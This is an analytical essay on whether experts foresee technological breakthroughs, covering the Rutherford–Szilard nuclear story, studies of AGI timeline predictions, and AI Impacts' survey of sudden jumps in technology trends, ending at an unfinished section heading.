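# Do Experts Miss Breakthroughs? Track Records of AI Prediction and the History of Sudden Technological Progress

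## Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and how such stories are chosen

Technology forecasting has a poor reputation, largely because of a handful of stories about famous scientists who called something impossible or very distant shortly before somebody did it. People who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, use these stories to argue that experts could miss AGI too. They reason that if the best physicists of the 1930s could not see nuclear energy coming, AI researchers who call AGI distant may be no more reliable, and it could arrive with little warning from them.

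People tend to confuse abrupt advances with unexpected ones. An advance is abrupt if a capability leaps far past its earlier trend, and unexpected if the people best placed to foresee it did not. A new bridge that cuts a journey from an hour to five minutes is abrupt but expected, because its opening date has been known for years. A technology can also improve steadily and still surprise people who were not watching. Nuclear weapons were clearly abrupt, since explosive power jumped when they arrived. The best known of these stories concerns whether they were also unexpected.

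### What Rutherford said and what physicists knew

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Advent calendar #23*, a 2011 post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the next day's report in The Times. Rutherford called the bombardment of atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine".

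Rutherford had in mind the machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used in his laboratory in 1932 to fire accelerated protons at lithium, splitting some of its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), far more than the proton had carried in. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so almost every proton failed to split one. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of what scientists expected from the atom, puts the success rate at one proton in 100 million. At that rate, even with protons of only 20,000 electron volts each, it would take two trillion electron volts to release 17 million, more than 100,000 times as much.

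Physicists already had a better projectile in the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in 1932. It carries no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. *Nature*'s report of the Leicester meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research" a few sentences before it repeated the moonshine warning. But nobody would know about fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium into two large pieces, for another five years.

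Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from tapes, he recalled thinking about it as he walked, stopping for a red light at Southampton Row, and having the idea of a chain reaction as he crossed. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain the reaction. Each reaction would supply the projectiles for the next, so it would no longer matter that an accelerator's projectiles rarely hit a nucleus. The reaction would also spread quickly, since about 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

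The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* dates the idea to 12 September, the day the Times report appeared. But in the account of Badash and colleagues, Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, left with nothing ("I was thrown out of Rutherford's office", he told a friend), and only then turned to neutrons, a sequence that is hard to fit into one day.

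Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He wrongly suspected beryllium. He filed for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret, but he could not interest other physicists. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first chemical sign of fission. A month after sending his letter, Szilard cabled London to ignore it. The first controlled chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

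### The argument that rests on these stories

The philosopher Toby Ord tells the Rutherford story in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, alongside two similar ones. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and within four years he was overseeing one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew in 1903. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already used the same cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), adding that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also used them, and Fermi and Wright appear again on the page for an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

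The argument has some force because Fermi and Wright each knew as much about the technology as anyone alive, and each was within a few years of achieving what he had thought remote. If it looked remote even to them, then experts will say "remote" whether a technology is fifty years off or two, and a listener cannot tell which. The essay claims that key developments very often "still seem decades away" five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the inner circle. Yudkowsky concludes that only a working AGI will serve as an alarm that everyone recognises.

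Ord makes a weaker claim. He grants that a confident denial from eminent scientists is some reason to doubt a technology, but not a reason to bet our lives against it, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". His argument depends largely on the stakes, since a source that is wrong one time in twenty is reliable enough for most planning but not for ruling out a catastrophe. Still, three stories of failure don't establish a track record, which would require comparing all of someone's forecasts, including the correct ones, with what happened.

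### How the stories hold up

Michael Aird reexamined the cases in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), taking much of his material from Ord's own footnotes. He largely agreed with Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thought the cases supported them less clearly than the stories suggest.

Ord writes in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism grated on Szilard and set him looking for a way to do what Rutherford had ruled out. The forecast therefore helped to cause its own refutation a day later, and the idea of a chain reaction was not about to arrive that week without it. A reader replied to Aird that this makes technology look less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his remark, and Aird partly conceded the point. The reader seems right about predictability, but we can't tell how near the technology was from the one-day gap, which only measures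 how quickly Szilard took up a challenge.

In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford dismissed as moonshine the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about that. Europhysics News (2011) also notes that the remark holds for single reactions and that only a chain reaction makes it wrong. In a harsher passage from a 1939 biography, quoted by the editors of Szilard's memoir, Rutherford says of commercially useful atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to" control it. This was a forecast, and it was wrong. Newspapers largely ignored the qualifications. A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded", told New Zealanders that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

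The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford did not believe his own denials. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin called them "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful new weapon. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could produce them using little energy.

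Badash and colleagues also report, however, that years earlier Rutherford assured an old friend that he slept soundly, and that large-scale atomic disintegration would have happened long ago on so old a planet if it were feasible. After Szilard's visit, Rutherford told the first person he met in the corridor how astonished he was. In an interview on Web of Stories, Edward Teller remembered a talk in which Rutherford spent twenty minutes or more on the foolishness of people who hoped for nuclear energy. The private remarks suggest that Rutherford meant what he said publicly, at least about accelerators. Ord replies that even if Jenkin is right, the public statements of authorities were still not to be trusted. Aird would limit that lesson to subjects where experts have a motive to keep quiet.

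Early in 1939, after news of fission reached America, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He then called it a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means they may die of it.

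A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If Fermi was well calibrated, the chain reaction may have been that one time in ten. Judging whether he was would take a long and fairly chosen list of his forecasts, not just this one. He also moved quickly after experiments in Paris and New York showed, by March and April, that fission releases more than one neutron on average, and he was soon working with Szilard on how to arrange the uranium.

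The supplement criticizes people who invent good reasons for Fermi's first reaction, such as that the Earth has not already blown up in a nuclear cascade. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. The reply is sound, but physicists did use this argument at the time. Rutherford had used it with his friend, and Otto Frisch, who worked out the theory of fission with Lise Meitner, at first concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there must be too few neutrons for a chain reaction. An argument misled good physicists, which is more troubling for expert judgment than if a gut feeling had misled them.

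The Wright story has the weakest support. It comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur Wright recalled something he had told his brother Orville seven years earlier. Aird suggests that Wright may have made the remark up, misremembered it, or said it once in a bad mood. Even if he meant it, the remark was private, so it is little guide to the forecasts experts make in public.

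For thirty years, other scientists said they expected atomic energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, described the Earth in 1903 as a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for a detonator. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights were the basis for the energy calculations, told the British Association in 1922 that controlling this energy might be humanity's greatest achievement. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought atomic energy was inevitable, either in the near future or perhaps after a century. J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had travelled to the moon. In 1934 Lev Landau said that scientists needed to find a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, which is Szilard's idea.

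All of these come from Badash and colleagues, whose list on the other side includes Robert Millikan, Einstein and Arthur Eddington. Niels Bohr's entry is worse than Rutherford's. In a formal address in January 1936, he said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He was not dismissing a particular machine or answering a heckler, and fission was discovered within three years. An article in UnHerd argues that a layperson in 1933 who saw Soddy and Rutherford disagree should have been uncertain, and that uncertainty about a weapon of that kind is already frightening. This argument does not require experts to be usually wrong.

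Secrecy explains much of the surprise at Hiroshima. Few people knew of the American project. Nobody told Harry Truman about it while he was vice president, and most of those who worked on it did not know its purpose. Still, more people knew than the headlines version implies. Aird points out that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and that Soviet leaders knew of the German and American ones. The idea was also public. A Washington newspaper put fission on its front page on 28 January 1939, though it reported no practical use for the power as yet. Airminded's *The next next war* (2007) records that in the spring of 1945, during the founding conference of the United Nations in San Francisco, the Earl of Darnley told Parliament that an atomic bomb had been almost ready.

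Aird adds that AI research was far more open when he wrote than physics was during the war. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that the relevant question is how open AI research will be when the decisive advances come.

### Four failures out of how many?

Even if every story were accurate, the way they were chosen could still mislead. Selection bias is error that arises when the way someone picks cases depends on the thing being studied, and a person who wants to show that experts fail will pick failures. The AGI argument needs a base rate, meaning how often such forecasts fail across the whole class, including the forecasts nobody retells because they came true. Aird notes in a footnote that a searcher would be almost as likely to find four such cases if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

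In a hypothetical example, 1,000 expert forecasts each have the same independent chance of being wrong, and a searcher finds every failure.

| Chance that a forecast is wrong | Searcher finds at least four failures | Four forecasts drawn at random are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | over 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 1 in 16 |

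The searcher is almost as likely to find four failures if experts are wrong 1% of the time as if they are wrong 50% of the time, so finding them is almost no evidence about which rate is true. Four failures in four random draws would be about six million times more likely at 50% than at 1%, so four cases would be enough to distinguish the two rates if they had been chosen at random. Finding four failures is evidence against a near-zero error rate, as the top row shows, but its strength depends on how many forecasts were searched. With 10,000 forecasts, even an error rate of 0.1% would yield at least four failures 99% of the time.

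The real list is also weaker than four separate draws because its cases overlap. Aird counts Rutherford, Fermi, nuclear engineering in general and the Wrights, and the first three all concern nuclear technology. He wondered whether writers keep returning to these murky examples because clear ones are scarce, though he admitted he had not searched for any. Bohr's address suggests that wider reading would turn up clear ones.

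Kokotajlo's comment contains the best reply to these concerns, which is that cherry-picking matters less when there are few cases to pick from. If there are only 100 or so important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aircraft both took nearly the whole world by surprise, then the rate of total surprise is at least 2%, even if someone chose those two examples to make a point. The rate could be higher, because nobody has checked the other 98. The estimate also assumes that both cases were total surprises, which is generous for nuclear energy, since Soddy, Aston and Landau had discussed the possibility openly. Still, a 2% chance matters when the technology in question might be the most dangerous on the list, and Aird accepted Kokotajlo's point.

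Another commenter objected to the defence of Fermi, arguing that an expert who privately puts a probability at 10% but publicly calls it "remote" misleads people about as badly as one who is wrong. If experts habitually talk this way, the commenter added, nobody can learn from listening to them whether AGI is near. Aird replied that people can ask for the number, as Rabi did. But readers of the Otago Daily Times couldn't do that, because they weren't in the room with the expert.

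A single expert failure, however it was found, refutes the claim that a thing must be impossible because an eminent scientist said so. Aird readily concedes this, and notes that in places Ord and Yudkowsky are claiming nothing more. But such stories cannot support Yudkowsky's "very often", which is a claim about frequency.

These stories also don't show which way experts usually err. Every case on the list is a forecast that put the technology too late, because only such cases support the argument. On MetaFilter, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

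## Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, avoided hand-picked stories by examining every prediction they could find about AGI, which they called human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with risks from advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for MIRI, searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions. Many gave no date, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies, but 95 were timeline predictions, meaning statements of when AGI will arrive.

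Few predictions came in a form that could be charted directly, so Armstrong reduced each to one "median" year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If someone named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's date. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or for AI far beyond human level, since the set had about as many of one kind as of the other. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he judged from the passage whether the author meant a range or a deadline.

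These choices can shift a date by decades. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, yet Armstrong's method could put them fifty years apart. Armstrong published the data and invited others to produce their own medians. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he admitted that the set includes a prediction he made himself in 2007, for the year 2207, which he no longer believed.

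### Reasons to expect poor forecasts

Psychologists have found that experts tend to judge well when a task is repeated, can be broken into parts, and soon shows them whether they were right. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next day. Someone who says AGI is thirty years away is making a one-off judgment about a machine that has never existed, and won't learn for decades whether it was accurate. Other experts will also disagree about which evidence matters. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecasters' favour is that people expect and tolerate errors in this field.

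This is a reason to doubt that anyone has much skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't show how poor the forecasts are or whether they will be too early or too late. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that experts predict some things very well, including the outcomes of chemical reactions, and guesses that AI forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds of forecast but may still be fairly informative.

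Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough labour and money, and people predict it tolerably well. Video games, for example, take a lot of creative work and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is a new idea that opens up a field, and it is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Its age suggested to them that it was probably not about to be solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later.

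The arrival of AGI may be harder to predict than the proof of a theorem, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove. If AGI needs new insights, nobody knows what they are. Many predictors in the database ignored this difficulty and assumed AGI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. These are forecasts of grind, and they work only if AGI requires nothing but more computing power, an assumption the predictors often didn't argue for.

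### How the dates were spread

The 95 predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. If two people are fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. In a discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong said he had the impression that predictors rarely cited one another and that many dates were individual guesses. The disagreement is a strong reason not to trust any single forecaster. It is weaker evidence against the group as a whole, since the true date could still lie near the middle of the range.

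Predictions that AGI was 16 to 25 years away were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). A common joke is that forecasters always put AI twenty years away, which is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough that they will have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of such a habit.

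A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted date never gets closer. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always put the date by which it is 50% likely about twenty years ahead, so that date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. The 3.4% might be wrong, but the moving date alone would not prove that.

The paper also tested a suspicion about forecasters called the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed on his website, The Technium, in 2007 that people predict exciting technologies for the last years of their lives. He argued that people can't imagine the world after their death and so place their forecasts before it. A less charitable explanation is that they hope AI will arrive in time to save them from dying.

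Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. Armstrong's first attempt, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), had reported 6 out of 37. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions would fall in that range by chance. A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits, as the law implies they should, since they have fewer years left. AI Impacts found a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero, so the law probably doesn't hold for AGI.

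### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, which would suggest that expertise added nothing. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, who worked at AI Impacts, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. She could find no column in the published data that divided people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had evidently used a column that recorded how each prediction was argued, with categories including "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority".

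The label "expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, matching the paper's count of experts, and the other 33 matched its count of non-experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group, and the journalist Brad Darrach was in the expert group.

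Grace thought only about ten entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. That was enough to invalidate the finding. The paper had compared predictions made on authority alone with predictions made in other ways, and the similarity between the two groups shows little about whether experts know more.

Both authors accepted the correction. In a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. He was embarrassed but glad they had shared the data, which let Grace catch the mistake. He also argued that the paper's broader conclusion didn't depend on the comparison, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research gave reasons to expect little skill. The first and third points are sound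 but limited, and the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem.

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the data and sorted people by what they worked on. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It also dropped some entries that had been collected in a biased way. In one case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never, but the dataset included only the "within seventy years" answers as predictions.

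The table shows AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000. AI Impacts dated each prediction by the first year in which it implied AGI would more likely than not exist. The last two columns show figures Armstrong supplied to Grace to replace the faulty comparison.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year for AGI | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
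| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong's percentages must include some earlier predictions, since 13% of six is not a whole number of people. Even with those included, the 13% is probably one person out of eight. In groups this small, a single new prediction could change a percentage noticeably.

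The groups do appear to differ, contrary to what the paper reported. People who worked on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside all three fields expected it later still. Perhaps AGI researchers knew something the others did not. Or perhaps optimists are more likely to choose a career in AGI, so their dates partly reflect their initial hopes. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts favours the second explanation and thinks the resulting error could be decades, but acknowledges that the data cannot rule out real expertise. If AI Impacts is right, the people closest to the subject are likely to predict AGI too early, unlike the physicists in the nuclear stories, whose predictions were too late.

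The finding that predictors favoured dates about twenty years ahead held up better than the claim about experts. In Armstrong's new figures, 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, and he thought every group except "others" still favoured that range, as far as the sparse data could show.

### Who makes a public prediction

Wang and Potter collected mostly statements that people had chosen to make. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a strong reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while someone who expects it in 150 years will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a subtler example: if ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AGI before then will mention it, but the others may leave it out, so their later expectations go unrecorded.

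Surveys should be less affected by this, because people usually answer anonymously and agree to take part before seeing the questions. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The AI researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers in the dataset. Participants in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040, compared with 2033 in the statements. The AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave 2031, slightly earlier than the statements. In three comparisons, the survey median fell within the range of the statements.

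AI Impacts estimates that people who volunteer a prediction give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey, though in its piece on publication it says less than a decade. The estimate is rough because the groups don't match exactly and Kruel's interviews are in both the dataset and the list of surveys.

The same effect may partly explain early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. The dataset has six predictions from before 1980, and all of them gave a shorter wait for AGI than the overall median of thirty years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares them with an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, whose 63 respondents gave a median answer of fifty years. Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the figure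 is crude. Still, it suggests that the six who spoke publicly may have been more optimistic than their colleagues.

The dataset also left out the most pessimistic people, those who said AI was impossible, because their statements had no date to record. Armstrong noted that many people were willing to say this in the early days of computing. The dataset contains no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. Later, people seemed to say "never" less often and "in a century or two" more often, which gave Armstrong a date to record. A study of nuclear energy built on the same rules would have left out Rutherford, who called it "moonshine" without giving a date.

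### Why every failure so far was too early

By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the predictions had passed without AGI arriving. Most of these predictions were made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. The failed predictions had placed AGI about as far in the future as predictions in general did, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes.

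AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample of old ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AGI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups have. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Short predictions will therefore be overrepresented among the failures even if forecasters' habits never change. If the failures nevertheless resemble the full set, newer forecasters have probably been predicting AGI at different distances than older forecasters did, which would be mildly good news about the newer forecasters.

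AI Impacts avoided this problem by comparing old and new predictions directly. It found that forecasters before and after 2000 expected AGI in a similar number of years. For any number of years ahead, the shares of the two groups expecting AGI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to what happened in AI over those decades. The evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another and it can be reasonable to keep predicting AGI the same number of years away.

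The 15 failures also can't show whether forecasters tend to predict AGI too early or too late. Until AGI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. Someone who said in 2012 that AGI was a century away might be as badly wrong as Niels Bohr was about nuclear energy in 1936, but nobody could show it until AGI arrived. Errors like Bohr's and Rutherford's could therefore be common among AGI predictions without a single proven case. The nuclear stories are biased the other way, towards forecasts that were too late.

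The median of the original 95 dates was 2030, and it stayed at 2030 after AI Impacts revised the set. At least half of the dates are therefore 2030 or later, and as of December 2026 they are untested. If AGI arrives before 2030, they will all have been too late.

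## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps, and the case of nuclear weapons

Older technologies, unlike AGI, have records going back decades or centuries, which show how often progress jumped ahead of its trend. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo collected such records for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020) to get a starting estimate of how likely AI is to advance in a sudden jump. Their figures measure how abrupt the progress was, not whether it surprised people.

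### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each case they investigated, they looked for a quantity that people had measured over a long period, and their choice often depended on what data existed. For cotton gins, which remove seeds from cotton, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they had yet to investigate about fifty of the suggestions at the end of 2019.

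For each new data point, AI Impacts decided what the trend had been until then, usually a straight line or steady percentage growth. It calculated how many years that trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by two a year, and five years later a new machine took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the machine came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity. It recorded those of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". Because the years that passed are subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once has no discontinuity.

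Last, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it. If so, the discontinuity was called "robust". Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but the records are so thin that the researchers may have missed machines in between. The printing press has no robust discontinuity either. The output of books began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but the figures are too sparse and noisy for any one of them to stand out.

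### Nuclear weapons as a worked example

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the blast from one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, the factor for the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2, an average of one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had a factor of about 4,500, which is 2,250 times the previous best, or slightly more than eleven further doublings. At the earlier rate, that much progress would have taken about 5,600 years.

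AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming a straight-line trend, or leaving out early gunpowder, still gives over 3,000 years. A handful of explosives spread over a millennium is too few to establish which figure is best, but the bomb is far outside the trend under every estimate.

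Nuclear weapons brought no such leap in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make and had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, which comes to $16,800 per ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, about $20 billion, among the nine bombs built by 1946 gives $111,000 per ton.

These numbers are rough. The price of the bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, just before take-off, whether he knew what it cost, and the pilot answered "About $25 million" in the money of the day. The TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb, so it understates what a conventional bomb cost. The numbers are too rough to show which was cheaper in 1945, but they make a jump in cost-effectiveness equal to thousands of years of progress very unlikely.

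In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts offers a theory about why the two measures differ. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that its usefulness per dollar would barely rise. If this is right, economic value should rise more smoothly than technical scores, though nuclear weapons are the only case AI Impacts offers in support.

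Cost per ton may also be the wrong measure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing. One reader replied that even the early bombs let a single mission do what had taken a whole bombing campaign, and suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target. Others pointed out that in the late 1940s the United States had few bombs and only slow aircraft to carry them.

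People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of a different kind of suddenness, in which a chain reaction takes off only once a pile of uranium reaches a critical mass. Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared this to an AI that becomes good enough to improve itself. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this threshold describes what happens inside one pile and has little to do with why nuclear weapons were so much stronger than earlier weapons. Conventional explosives also rely on chain reactions, though chemical ones. The leap came from switching to nuclear energy, which is vastly more concentrated than chemical energy, with no energy source of intermediate density.

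Grace also considers whether the need for a critical mass explains the leap by ruling out small, weak nuclear bombs. It explains very little of the leap. The first nuclear explosion came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, so even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over that time, each year's progress would have equaled about a thousand years at the old rate. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, and warns readers not to conclude from the bomb that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly.

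Korzekwa thinks the circumstances of the project mattered as well. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he notes that the first version of a new technology is almost always too poor to be much use. This was true of the first laser, even though lasers improve on other light sources at least as much as nuclear weapons improve on TNT. The Manhattan Project skipped this stage because it needed a working weapon quickly and in secret, and its materials were too scarce to use on crude test devices. A commenter objected that the Hiroshima bomb was itself the crude version, since it was simple and inefficient but still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but replied that the bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which was a strong reason not to build a useless one first.

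### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
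| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
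| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Blast per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

When every trend is given equal weight, the average chance of a large robust discontinuity in a trend was 0.1% per year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower figure, about 0.02% for discontinuities, mostly because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. Although the jumps were rare, on average they made up 14% of all the progress in a trend.

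Some of the ten jumps came more from ambition than from technology. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and by many measures was not surpassed in size for four decades. Its place on the list also depends on how the trend is drawn. Ship sizes had been growing at an increasing rate, and if the trend includes that acceleration, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that engineers could have built one well before anyone wanted it.

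Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped by more than ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and its most striking point, in about 2008, was only four or five years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling images in 2012 helped start the current era of AI, was a few years ahead of its rivals' trend. That result is weak evidence, because the image-labelling contest had been running for only two years, so there was barely a trend to compare it with.

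### How common such jumps really are

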